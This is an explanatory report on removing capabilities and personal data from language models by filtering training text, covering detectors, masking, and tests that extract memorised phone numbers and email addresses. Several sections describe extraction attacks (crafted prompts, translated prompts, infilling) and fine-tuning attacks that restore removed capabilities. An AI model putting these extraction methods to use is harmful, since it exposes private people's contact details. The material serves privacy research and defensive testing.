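# Removing capabilities from language models by excluding training data: methods, durability and limits for safety

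## What data exclusion can take out of a language model

Data exclusion, or data filtering, means keeping chosen material out of a language model's training text so that the model never learns it. A language model is a program that has learned from a huge body of writing to predict how a text continues; ChatGPT and Gemini are language models with further training. Some developers use exclusion to protect private people whose phone numbers and addresses appear on the web. Others want a model that cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, however the request is worded. The technique is much the same in both cases, but the odds of success differ, mostly because of the kind of thing the developer is trying to remove.

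### How things get into a model

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model reads text in small units called tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model, to reduce the error slightly. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and programming languages, and memorizes some passages word for word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that developers specify how models learn but not what they learn. Developers therefore have no list of capabilities inside the model from which to delete one, but they can leave documents out of the training data.

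Mid-training, which some papers call annealing, comes next. It is a shorter stage on selected, higher-quality text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent. Part of post-training teaches the model to imitate good answers. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, followed by two-stage mid-training and then four weeks of reinforcement learning, during which the model produced over 100 million attempts at tasks. Research models are far smaller but can follow a similar order. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a study of filtering hazardous biology out of training text, reports 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of mid-training.

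Excluded material can enter training at any of these stages. A developer who filters the pretraining text may reintroduce the removed material by mid-training on an unfiltered collection of scientific papers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes much of the text itself while attempting tasks, so there may be no document to filter. The developer mainly controls what the model learns there by choosing the tasks.

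### Weights and context

A model's parameters, also called weights, store what it has learned and stay the same from one conversation to the next. The context is the text available to the model while it answers, such as the user's question, an attached document or web search results. If an answer contains a phone number, the model may have memorised it during pretraining or a search may have just retrieved it, and the user often cannot tell which.

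Researchers can distinguish what a model knows from its weights from what it reads in its context by running the same test twice. EleutherAI had another model write multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of biology papers, then posed the questions once with the abstract in the context ("open-book") and once without it ("closed-book"). In the closed-book version, the model has only its weights to draw on. The distinction matters because data exclusion changes the weights but not the context.

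### Fixed rules and trained refusals

Taken literally, "hard-coding" a model not to know or reveal something means setting a fixed rule about what it may learn or what it may say. *Privacy designed with intelligence* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a rule of the first kind, under which OpenAI leaves out known personal-data aggregators and sites known for spam or illegal content so that the model does not learn from them. An output block is a rule of the second kind, in which a separate program checks the model's answer for certain strings and stops them before they reach the user. The outcome does not depend on the model's judgement about the request in either case.

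Refusal training, by contrast, teaches the model during post-training to decline certain requests, but the material it declines to share stays in the weights. The refusal is a learned tendency that a user can sometimes get past with an unusual enough phrasing (a "jailbreak"). Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most current safeguards are added after pretraining and are easy for adversaries to bypass, and that the natural alternative is to shape the model's capabilities during pretraining. As EleutherAI illustrates, a model that never learned how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help to someone trying to make one, even if it never refuses.

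Developers can combine data exclusion with trained behaviour. OpenAI uses both for personal information, and its *Consumer privacy* page describes removing personal identifiers from training sets "wherever possible". That qualification matters because even a strict exclusion rule can miss some data. A program has to recognise personal details, such as phone numbers, before the rule can apply to them, and this is hard to do across trillions of tokens.

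### Four kinds of target

The things a developer might want to exclude fall roughly into four kinds:

- an arbitrary string, such as one person's phone number or the code on one gift card;
- a format, such as what phone numbers look like in general;
- knowledge of a subject, such as dual-use virology (the part of the field that serves vaccine makers and could also serve an attacker);
- a skill, such as finding flaws in software.

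Excluding a fact from the training data reliably stops a model from working it out only if the fact is arbitrary, like a random string. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a theoretical paper on hallucination (the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently), separates systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The fact that 17 is less than 252,395 is systematic. A model can get it right without having seen that comparison, because it follows from how numbers work. Arbitrary facts in the training data don't help a model infer those left out. In the paper's idealised case, every candidate that the training data did not confirm is equally likely to be true, so if a missing fact has K such candidates, the best possible guess is right with probability 1/K.

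Excluding data removes a fact more easily when few documents contain it, and birthdays are the standard example. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) contrasts Einstein's birthday, which appears in many places, with birthdays that appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. In its example, each birthday question has 364 wrong answers and one right one, so a model trained without that obituary can do no better than about 1 in 365. Removing Einstein's birthday would mean finding every page that mentions it.

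Real phone numbers and email addresses are often less arbitrary than they look. Someone's city suggests their area code, and their work email address may be easy to infer from a colleague's if the company builds every address from first name and surname. Excluding a personal detail from the training data therefore removes it for good only if the detail is arbitrary enough that it can't be inferred from other data.

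A format, by contrast, is hard to exclude because it is a short rule that almost any handful of examples will teach. To keep a model from learning what a phone number looks like, a developer would have to remove the numbers of pharmacies, railway companies and emergency lines along with the private ones, plus every page that states the rule in words. This would also make the model less useful for tasks that depend on the format, such as checking web forms or blacking out phone numbers in documents, so developers seem to have little reason to do it.

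Some facts in virology, such as the measured result of a particular experiment, can hardly be derived from other knowledge, so a model would struggle to reconstruct them if every paper reporting them were missing from its training data. Much of the rest is closely connected to general biology and chemistry, and a capable model that keeps those subjects could use them to infer some of what was excluded. How much a given model can infer has to be tested. It presumably increases as models reason better, so a result for a small model may not hold for a large one.

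A skill is even harder to trace to a set of documents. Finding a flaw in a program means reading the code, working out what it should do, and noticing where it does something else. If a developer leaves out published exploits and hacking tutorials, the model may well lose particular tricks. But the ability to read code closely comes from training on code in general, and developers are trying to improve that ability. Reflection AI's mid-training data for Beam has separate parts for competitive programming, software engineering and command-line use, and its reinforcement learning covers the same areas. Its engineers saw capabilities keep rising as they used more computing power for reinforcement learning, with no sign of a plateau. Wanting a model to write excellent software conflicts with wanting it to be unable to find bugs in that software.

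### A phone number and a gift card, by arithmetic

Some arithmetic shows how differently two arbitrary strings can behave. Telephone numbers in the United States, Canada and 18 other countries share one format, which NANPA, the body that administers the scheme, writes as NXX-NXX-XXXX. N is any digit from 2 to 9 and X any digit from 0 to 9. Each NXX group therefore has 8 × 10 × 10 = 800 possible values and the last four digits have 10,000, so the number of possible forms is

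800 × 800 × 10,000 = 6.4 billion.

There are many possible phone numbers, so guessing one particular person's is hard. Knowing the area code cuts the possibilities to 8 million, and knowing the next three digits as well cuts them to 10,000. An invented number is much more likely to belong to somebody. The FCC's *Numbering Resource Utilization in the United States* (2026), a report by the American telecommunications regulator, counts about 1.04 billion numbers assigned to end users at the end of 2024. That is roughly one in six of all possible numbers, and the true share is higher because the count leaves out Canada and the other countries in the numbering scheme. A model that has learned which area codes and exchanges are in service would produce real numbers more often. The blocks that American carriers held contained about 1.79 billion numbers, and 58.1% of those were assigned, so an invented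 number with a realistic beginning has about an even chance or more of reaching somebody's phone.

Excluding training data can break a model's link between a name and a phone number, but it cannot stop the model from making up a number that happens to belong to someone. *El extraño caso del hombre* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports a Spanish case in which Fernando, a 39-year-old engineer, received at least eight calls or messages between August and October 2026 that were meant for businesses, including an online pharmacy and a bicycle shop. Where he could trace the source, it was mostly Google's Gemini Flash, and once ChatGPT. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026), the safety researcher Linda Petrini thinks the number may have been on old commercial pages that ended up in the systems' data. José Hernández-Orallo, a researcher affiliated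 with Cambridge, suggests that the models may simply have invented it. Language models do not produce digits perfectly at random, so some combinations can recur. Google also pointed to a possible hallucination. An ordinary web search for the number finds nothing, but that doesn't settle which explanation is right. Better filtering would have prevented the calls if the models had memorised the number from old pages, but not if they had invented it.

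Gift-card codes are another story. Suppose a retailer issues random codes of 16 characters, each a letter or a digit, which gives 36 symbols to choose from. The number of possible codes is

36^16 ≈ 8 × 10^24.

A machine testing a billion codes a second would need about 250 million years to try every possible code. Even if a billion valid cards were in circulation, only one guess in 8 million billion would match one. (A retailer that numbers its cards in sequence loses this protection.) A model that produces a working, randomly assigned code almost certainly got it from the training text or the context. If the code was only in the training text, removing every copy solves the problem completely.

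Removing gift-card codes from a model's training data would not do much to prevent fraud. In a typical gift-card scam, the caller persuades someone to buy a card and read out the code over the phone. The fraudster needs a convincing story and perhaps a patient voice, and a model with no codes in its weights can write the script just as well. This is an inference from how the scam works, not a research finding, but it suggests asking before any filtering project whether the harm depends on the material the developer proposes to remove.

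### Four ways back

Something a developer has excluded can return by four routes.

1. **Missed data.** The filter overlooks some copies, perhaps because they are in another language or an odd layout, and the model learns from those.
2. **Further training.** Someone trains the finished model on the missing material. If the aim is to restore a capability that the developer removed, this is a fine-tuning attack, but a later training stage can have the same effect by accident.
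3. **Context and tools.** A user pastes the material into the conversation, or the model finds it with a search engine.
4. **Inference.** The model works the missing thing out from what it still has.

The four kinds of target differ in how exposed they are to each of the four routes. A model cannot infer an arbitrary string, but it can recover one by any of the other three routes, and a single overlooked web page or search result is enough. For a skill, inference is probably the easiest route, because a model may rebuild the skill from abilities that nobody wanted to remove.

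### Why durability matters most for open weights

A company that runs its model on its own servers can block outputs, watch for suspicious requests, close accounts, and fix a gap in these safeguards soon after someone finds it. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further, has none of these protections once it is on someone else's machine. The output filter is a separate program that the new owner doesn't have to install, and the developer can't recall the downloaded copies.

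Refusal training is included in a model's released weights, but it can be removed afterward. Reflection AI reports that its open-weight model Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures describe the model as released. EleutherAI considers safeguards borrowed from server-based models trivial to remove by fine-tuning, and notes that users can remove them by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose.

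Exclusion appeals to open-weight developers because the model they release does not contain the excluded material. An attacker has to find that material and teach it to the model, which takes data, computing power and some competence. EleutherAI describes this as tamper resistance. It does not expect a filtered model to withstand training on unlimited good data, but hopes filtering will be enough to stop attackers who have little data.

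## Finding and removing phone numbers, codes and personal details

According to its August 2025 privacy document, OpenAI first drops websites that aggregate personal data from its training corpus, then removes duplicate content, and finally runs a detector over the remaining text and masks what it finds. The detector introduces most of the errors. The first two steps are crude but easy to automate because they don't require recognizing phone numbers.

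### Whole sites and duplicate pages

People-search sites and data brokers publish many pages of names with addresses and phone numbers, so a developer can exclude the entire site without inspecting each page. In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) searched for personal information in two collections that developers used for earlier language models: C4, about 365 million web documents, and the Pile, a mixture of 22 datasets that includes research papers, patents and subtitles. They then read the 100 C4 documents with the most detections, which had between 999 and 6,888 each. Thirty-one were lists of mobile numbers with the owners' full names, and eight were American voter lists with home addresses.

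About 98% of documents with personal data had six or fewer detections. A list of banned sites doesn't catch a mobile number in a forum post, and it covers only the sites somebody thought to list. It also removes everything else on those sites. Five of the hundred documents were family trees, which contain personal data but are also source material for historians.

The next step is to remove duplicates. Each appearance of a phone number in the training data pushes the model's parameters towards reproducing that number, so a number on 500 pages has this effect 500 times. *Surprise Masking* (Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, summarises the earlier research: models regenerate a passage much more readily when training repeats it, and removing duplicates lowers the risk. Deduplication also limits the damage from a detector's mistakes, because a number the detector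 misses appears fewer times in the corpus.

Deduplication usually compares documents or long passages, so it can miss a phone number that appears in the footers of hundreds of different pages. Tyagi and colleagues address this by masking every exact copy of a selected string within the same group of records.

### Patterns and checksums

The cheapest detector is a regular expression, a short formula for the shape of a string. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, print the one they use for American and Canadian phone numbers:

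```
\s+\(?(\d{3})\)?[-\.]*(\d{3})[-.]?(\d{4})(?!\d)
```

The pattern matches a space, three digits with or without brackets, any hyphens or full stops, three more digits, an optional separator and four final digits, in that order. It does not match if another digit follows.

| Text | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| call 415-555-0124 | True match | The digits come in groups of three, three and four |
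| MAXINT = 2147483647 | False match | This is the largest 32-bit signed integer, but it has ten digits and 214 is a Dallas area code |
| call +1-415-555-0124 | Miss | No space comes directly before the area code |

A second pattern matches numbers that begin with +1. Numbers from other countries need their own patterns, and none of these patterns match a number spelled out in words.

To reduce false matches, Subramani and colleagues check each hit against further rules. They look in the preceding 20 characters for words such as "isbn", "patent" and "tracking", confirm that the area code exists, and discard known false matches such as the first ten digits of pi. When they audited a sample by hand, only about three in ten of the remaining phone matches were real. They estimate that about 278,000 of the 1,275,862 matches in the whole Pile are actual phone numbers, so masking every match would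 also mask roughly a million other numbers.

The 2023 study found higher precision on C4. In a random sample of 200 phone detections for each method, a plain regular expression was right 67.5% of the time. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, which combines patterns with trained models, was right 95.5% of the time. The detectors differ, and so does the text. The Pile has many patents and a lot of science and mathematics, all of which are full of long numbers. Precision measured on ordinary web pages may therefore be a poor guide to precision on a corpus with more technical material.

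Payment card numbers are easier to detect in one respect, because the last digit is calculated from the others. To check a number with the Luhn checksum, a program counts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. In the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the 4 doubles to 8, seven of the 1s double to make 14, and the other eight 1s make 8. The total is 30, so the number passes. If the final digit were 2, the total would be 31 and the number would fail.

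A random string of digits still passes the check one time in ten, which matters in a corpus with millions of long numbers. International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stronger check, based on division by 97, that only about one random string in 97 would pass. In the 2023 audit, 98.5% of Presidio's IBAN detections were correct, against 7.5% for a regular expression without the checksum. For credit cards, at most 2.5% of either method's detections were correct.

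A retailer's random gift-card code has no such signature. Its last character doesn't depend on the others, so no calculation can separate it from an order number or a software licence key. The length and alphabet can vary from shop to shop too. The retailer can look the code up, but a developer filtering a corpus can't. (Gift cards that run on a payment network are an exception, since they have ordinary card numbers.)

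### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier uses the words around a string as well as the string itself. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a small detector built at Cisco that requires different evidence for different types of personal detail. An email address is often recognisable from its format alone, but a bare run of digits counts as a bank account number only if the surrounding text mentions something like banking or payments. Hsu and Berlin leave checksums to a later program, partly because the rules differ between countries and change over time.

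The best-documented detector is Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released with open weights in April 2026. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), it has 1.5 billion parameters, 50 million of them active, and can run on a laptop. It labels each token as background or as part of one of eight categories, including private phone numbers, account numbers and "secrets" such as passwords. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work.

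A detector's precision is the share of the text it flags that really is personal data, and its recall is the share of the personal data that it flags. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran Privacy Filter on 32 benchmarks without training it further and found that its scores depend heavily on the text.

| Test text | Precision | Recall | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic personal data (PII-Masking-300k) | 94% | 98% | OpenAI |
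| Synthetic personal data (AI4Privacy) | 86% | 85% | Uppala |
| Customer support, English | 46% | 84% | Uppala |
| Financial documents, English | 64% | 49% | Uppala |
| Medical consultations, synthetic | 32% | 82% | Uppala |
| Credentials in code | 75% | 97% | OpenAI |

The gap is partly due to scoring, since the OpenAI figures count tokens, whereas Uppala counted a detection only if its boundaries were exactly right. It is also partly due to disagreement about what personal data is. The medical benchmark labels only details of the person asking the question, so a correctly spotted name of somebody else counts as a false alarm. Hsu and Berlin found a similar disagreement when they relabelled a public benchmark under stricter definitions. In five categories, between 59% and 86% of all positive examples were positive only under the original labels. In one of these, "Don't forget to bring your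 YV9022888!", the benchmark labels the code as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence indicates a passport.

Uppala also reports that the filter failed almost completely on Ukrainian and Farsi, but that test used people's names in general text, and a filter meant to protect private individuals has reason to leave many of those names in place. The filter also did poorly on the English version. In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic personal data, it did much better on Russian and Arabic, with recall of 89% and 86%. Neither test shows how well it would work on ordinary Ukrainian or Farsi web pages.

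Detecting phone numbers depends heavily on context. In OpenAI's tests on short English examples, recall was 92% when a clue ("this is my home landline number") came before the number, 57% when it came after and 32% when it was missing. Recall for email addresses never dropped below 96%. The filter has to judge whether a phone number belongs to a private person, and a bare number doesn't show this, so some of the misses may reflect caution.

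Disguised numbers are even harder to detect. When OpenAI spelled digits out as words, Privacy Filter's recall was 67%. On the benchmark *REDACT* (2026), Presidio's recall was 2% for partial mentions and 7% for obfuscated ones. It was also 7% for the most sensitive information, compared with 74% and 77% for two large language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer small detectors have closed part of the gap. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports recall of 72% on legal text and 68% on medical text, which still leaves more than a quarter of the personal data in place. The detector's recall was slightly higher than Privacy Filter's in the same comparison, with fewer false alarms.

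### What a 99% detector leaves behind

Suppose, as an invented example, that a corpus contains 100 million phone numbers and a detector finds 99% of them:

100,000,000 × (1 − 0.99) = 1,000,000 numbers left.

If a training corpus contained 100 million people's phone numbers, a developer could truthfully advertise a 99% removal rate and still train on a million of them. With the 92% recall that Privacy Filter achieved when a clue came before the number, 8 million would remain. With the 32% it achieved on bare numbers, 68 million would. If only three in ten matches were real, as in the Pile audit, removing 99 million phone numbers would also mean masking 231 million strings that weren't phone numbers.

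Copies complicate the sum. If one person's number is on 100 pages and the detector misses each copy independently with probability 1%, the chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

On average, though, only one of the hundred copies survives, so the model is trained far less on reproducing it. But misses are not independent. If a website prints every number in a layout that the detector can't handle, all hundred copies may get through. Deduplication or spreading the mask helps most in such cases.

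Nobody knows the detectors' recall on a web-scale corpus, because measuring it would require people to read a large sample of raw text and mark everything the detectors missed. The audits of C4 and the Pile checked only what the detectors had flagged. Both teams did the checking themselves because using outside annotators would have exposed the personal data to more people.

### Leaked keys as a stand-in for gift-card codes

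There doesn't appear to be a published study of gift-card codes in training data. The nearest evidence is about passwords and API keys, the strings that programs send to an online service to prove they may use it. Like a gift-card code, an API key is often random and valuable to whoever holds it.

*Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes how the company Truffle Security scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train models on. The December 2024 archive held 2.67 billion pages. The scanner tested each suspected key or password with the service it belonged to and found 11,908 that worked, spread over 2.76 million pages. Of the working keys and passwords, 63% appeared on more than one page, and one key for the service WalkScore appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. The title slightly overstates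 the evidence, because DeepSeek's training set is not public and a developer's own filters may remove keys that are in the archive.

Random strings are hard to recognise as keys, so the scan tested whether they worked. A developer can't reasonably do that with gift cards, because it would mean querying retailers about millions of strings, most of which aren't codes. But a retailer can cancel a leaked card and issue a new one, just as Truffle Security worked with the affected services to revoke several thousand keys. Once the card is cancelled, it hardly matters whether a model has memorised the old code.

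Without a way to test the string, a filter can look for text that is hard to predict. This is the idea behind the surprise masking that Tyagi and colleagues propose. A reference model, which should not have seen the private data, assigns a probability p to each token given the text before it. For a window of n tokens, the surprise is

L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ).

If the reference model gives each of four tokens a probability of one in five, the surprise is about 1.6, compared with about 6.9 if each has a probability of one in a thousand. The method masks windows whose surprise exceeds a chosen threshold. A random code should score high wherever it appears and whatever format the retailer uses.

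Tyagi and colleagues tested surprise masking on programming conversations into which they had inserted invented usernames, file paths, recovery passwords and account IDs. The account IDs, such as 8K0C-QPSD-GDWC, look much like gift-card codes. Surprise masking greatly reduced what a model learned of these details, while Privacy Filter did little. Privacy Filter did better on credentials from real code repositories, because any surprise threshold low enough to catch the credentials also masked too much ordinary code. The surprise score does not distinguish secrets from other unfamiliar text, such as a rare chemical name or something new.

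### Dropping, masking or replacing

Once a detector has flagged a string, the developer can drop the whole document, mask the string, or replace it with a fake one. Tyagi and colleagues compared dropping with masking when teaching a model a new coding library from 11,250 programming conversations, 10,000 of which contained a private value. The model solved 66.9% of the test tasks within five attempts when the private strings were masked, but only 28.0% when every flagged conversation was dropped. The two methods protected the private values about equally well. Dropping left 293 conversations, which the model went through about 77 times.

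That is an extreme case, since the researchers had planted private values in almost nine-tenths of the material. With ordinary web text, how much a developer loses depends on which details they are looking for. Presidio detected 19.6 million phone numbers in C4's 365 million documents, so dropping every document with a hit would remove at most about 5% of them. It also detected 1.4 billion names, or about four per document, so dropping every document that contains a name would leave little to train on.

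In Tyagi and colleagues' experiments, masking means leaving the string in the text but not scoring the model's predictions of it during training. This preserves the context for the words that follow, but the developer can't safely publish the dataset because it still contains the private string. The researchers also offer no formal guarantee that the model learns nothing from the string.

The more common approach is to replace the string with a label. *From Data to Device* (2026), which documents the German-first model ELMOD, describes replacing email addresses, phone numbers, IBANs and card numbers in all the pretraining data, including the code. *The German Commons* (2025), which documents an open corpus of 154 billion tokens, gives a similar list that also includes IP addresses and web links. It publishes the replacement strings so that later users can find them and substitute something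 else. Both projects use regular expressions and Presidio. The ELMOD documentation calls regular expressions reliable for all four types of data it replaces, but the 2023 audit supports this claim much better for email addresses than for card numbers.

Labels also have a drawback, since ordinary writing doesn't contain them. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing post-training data, substitutes realistic fakes instead because, according to the paper, turning John Smith into a bracketed label damages the document and the questions and answers generated from it. The toolkit uses the same fake for a name throughout one sample, then discards the mapping so that nobody can link the person across samples. If the detector misses a real number, fakes also help hide it, because a reader can't easily tell it from the invented ones.

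An invented phone number may be in service, so a model trained on it could learn to give out a stranger's number. Numbers reserved for fiction, such as those from 555-0100 to 555-0199, avoid this.

None of these methods protects a person who can be identified from the rest of the text. Latanya Sweeney concluded that gender, date of birth and postal code together were enough to identify 87% of people in the United States (cited in Subramani et al., 2023). Tyagi and colleagues used Privacy Filter to mask 200 biographical transcripts, and an automated attacker still identified the person in 52% of them. When a large language model rewrote the transcripts instead, that fell to 7%.

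Rewriting cost about $25 per million tokens, against $0.16 for Privacy Filter. At those rates, processing 23.8 trillion tokens, the size of the corpus behind Reflection AI's Beam, would cost about $590 million with rewriting and $3.8 million with Privacy Filter. Large developers would presumably pay less per token, but the gap explains why they don't rewrite everything. Hsu and Berlin suggest having a small detector scan all the text and pass only the suspicious parts to a more expensive one.

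### Helplines and business numbers

A search pattern for phone numbers matches both private mobiles and public helplines. The American poison-control line, 800-222-1222, has ten digits, just like a home number. If a developer masks every match, the model can't learn the helpline's number from that corpus and may give a made-up one to someone who asks, unless it can search the web. Three-digit numbers such as 911 remain only because they are too short to match the pattern.

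A developer could keep a list of public numbers that the filter must leave unchanged. Page counts are not a reliable way to identify public numbers, since the WalkScore key was on tens of thousands of pages and was still a working credential. OpenAI instead has the classifier decide. Privacy Filter's phone category covers only numbers associated with a private person, and OpenAI has tuned an internal version with separate labels for private and public information, so that an official state residence counts as a public address.

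The distinction between business and personal numbers doesn't work for a self-employed electrician who uses one mobile for both. She put the number on her website for customers to call, but she may still not want a chatbot to give it out next to her home address. Public datasets differ on whether they label business phone numbers as personal data, so how a detector treats these numbers depends on which dataset it was trained on.

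## Testing whether removed personal data can still be extracted

In 2020, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-2 a prompt beginning "East Stroudsburg Stroudsburg", and the model continued with a real person's full name, phone number, email address and physical address (Carlini, 2020, *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models*). To find such passages, they had GPT-2 generate text from varied prompts and compared its confidence in each passage with that of a second, equally accurate model. If only GPT-2 was confident, it had probably memorised the passage. More than 600 of 1,800 candidate passages were in the training data. Many of the personal details each appeared in only one training document, though that document usually repeated them several times.

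A developer who has filtered a corpus still needs to test whether personal data can be extracted from the model, because nobody knows how many phone numbers the detectors missed. The main source of error in this test is that language models are very good at making up realistic phone numbers.

### Telling a memorised number from an invented one

In an extraction test, testers prompt the model thousands of times, collect every string in the output that looks like a phone number or email address, and look each one up in the training data. They also check how often the model produces correct details that were not in its training data, since some matches come from luck or from obvious patterns.

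Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, show how much it matters to check a model's output against its training data. They used models trained on the Pile, which contains a large public collection of emails from the energy company Enron, and listed the 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers they found in those emails. They gave GPT-Neo-1.3B 5,000 prompts such as "please send an email to". In an average run, it wrote 1,632 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 27 were on the list, and 939 phone numbers, of which 15 were. These are minimum counts, because the list doesn't include addresses and numbers that appear only in other parts of the Pile.

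Luck alone can't explain the 15 phone numbers. There are 6.4 billion possible North American numbers, so the chance that a random one is on the list is

27,262 / 6,400,000,000 ≈ 1 in 235,000.

At that rate, a set of 939 random numbers would contain a single match about once in 250 tries. But a model doesn't pick digits at random. Suppose it has learned the first six digits that a company's phone numbers share, and the training data contains 2,000 of the 10,000 possible numbers that start with them. If the model made up the last four digits, one in five of its numbers would match somebody's real number, even if it had memorised none of them.

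*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the answer was already in the prompt. It takes the longest run of characters that the prompt and the correct answer share, and divides its length by the length of the answer. If the prompt includes the fax number 415-555-0124 and the correct phone number is 415-555-0125, the first nine of ten digits match, so the overlap is 0.9.

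Researchers prompted multilingual models in 32 languages with the 100 tokens that preceded each personal detail in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The overlap between the prompt and the phone number averaged 0.85 when the model got the number right and 0.18 when it got it wrong. Among prompts with little overlap, the success rate fell to almost zero in every language. When overlap was high, the models also completed details from text they had never trained on.

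Makhlouf and colleagues count personal data as leaked whether the model copied it or worked it out. The difference matters little to the person whose address is revealed but a lot to the developer, because excluding data prevents only copying.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the practical risk is small, which seems a little too reassuring. When they asked the largest model to list phone numbers, only 0.28% of its answers were in the training data, but that was still 2,074 real numbers. Some of those may be chance matches or business lines.

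### Which details come out

Makhlouf and colleagues extracted real email addresses from GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021, without any knowledge of its training data. They prompted it 5,000 times with an email header whose sender, recipient and subject lines were blank. Its replies contained 374 different real Enron addresses, averaged over three runs. Prompting with the opening words of real Enron emails produced only slightly more, 413. The real text helped more with phone numbers, raising the count from 76 to 180.

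Repetition made a large difference. The researchers pooled all their runs, covering seven models and 315,000 outputs, and grouped the details by how often each appeared in the training data.

| Copies in the training data | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 6 to 13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14 to 49 (phones: 14 to 45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
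| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

A filter can therefore reduce extraction even if it misses some copies. Removing 99 of a phone number's 100 copies probably cuts the chance of extraction from about one in four to one or two in a hundred. But numbers that appear only once can still be extracted, as eight of those 564 numbers were.

Larger models leaked more in a comparison of four Pythia models, which share the same training data and differ only in size. Prompting with the blank header produced 6 real addresses from the model with 160 million parameters and 263 from the one with 1.4 billion. Today's leading models are far larger, but outsiders can't repeat the test on them because the developers don't publish the training data. For the same reason, much of this research relies on old models and the Enron emails.

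### Prompts in other languages

A tester who prompts only in English can miss personal data that prompts in other languages would extract. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web passages that led up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle, and used a model to translate them into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They searched the web for 200 translated passages of each type and found no exact match, so the tested models had probably never seen the translations. The table shows how many details three of the seven tested models completed correctly, out of 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers.

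| Model | Emails, English prompt | Emails, translated prompt | Phones, English prompt | Phones, translated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B (mostly English) | 726 | 108–121 | 495 | 5–21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (multilingual) | 329 | 183–195 | 388 | 55–111 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (multilingual) | 328 | 193–227 | 285 | 10–61 |

Translation leaves people's names unchanged, so a model could have inferred some of the email addresses from the names. But paraphrasing the English prompts cut the number of extracted email addresses and Twitter handles to between a quarter and a third of the original number. Rewording should have mattered less if the models had only been inferring them from names. The phone numbers are better evidence of memorisation because they can't be inferred from names, and the multilingual models still completed dozens of them from French, Italian and Spanish prompts.

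### Filling in the blanks

Most language models write from left to right, so testers usually give them the text before a phone number and see what follows. Diffusion language models instead fill gaps in a text, in any order, using the words on both sides. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tested them with training emails in which only the personal details were blank. An attacker could do the same if a court ordered a company to publish redacted records and the company had trained a model on the originals.

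Wang and Asokan fine-tuned two diffusion models on 10,000 Enron emails in five passes and compared each with its original version. Many extraction tests lack this control, in which both versions fill in the same blanks in the same surrounding text. The original LLaDA-8B filled in 1.4% of the email addresses correctly, and the fine-tuned version filled in 40.5%. For phone numbers, the rate rose from 0.3% to 28.9%. Dream-7B went from 2.1% to 10.8% on email addresses and from 0.1% to 35.8% on phone numbers. Clues in the surrounding text can account for only the original models' rates.

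Given only the text before each address, the fine-tuned LLaDA recovered 16.3% of email addresses, so a conventional test would have missed more than half of what an attacker could extract. Diffusion models don't necessarily leak more than left-to-right models, though. LLaMA-2-7B, a left-to-right model fine-tuned on the same emails, recovered 35.9% from the preceding text. That rose to about 50% when the researchers generated 16 candidates for each blank and kept the one that best fitted the text after it.

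The researchers then trained the fine-tuned LLaDA further on ordinary chat data. It recovered fewer email addresses than before, but about as many phone numbers. Developers therefore can't count on later training to make a model forget personal data.

### Removing one layer of addresses exposes the next

If a test extracts people's addresses from a model, and the model is retrained without them, a second test can extract other people's addresses instead. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*.

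They inserted Enron email addresses into a collection of Wikipedia text, each address exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They first made sure that the model did not already produce any of the addresses. They then gave the fine-tuned model 25,000 prompts, each a ten-token snippet of web text, and searched the replies for addresses from the training data. The model used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, which largely removes chance from the replies.

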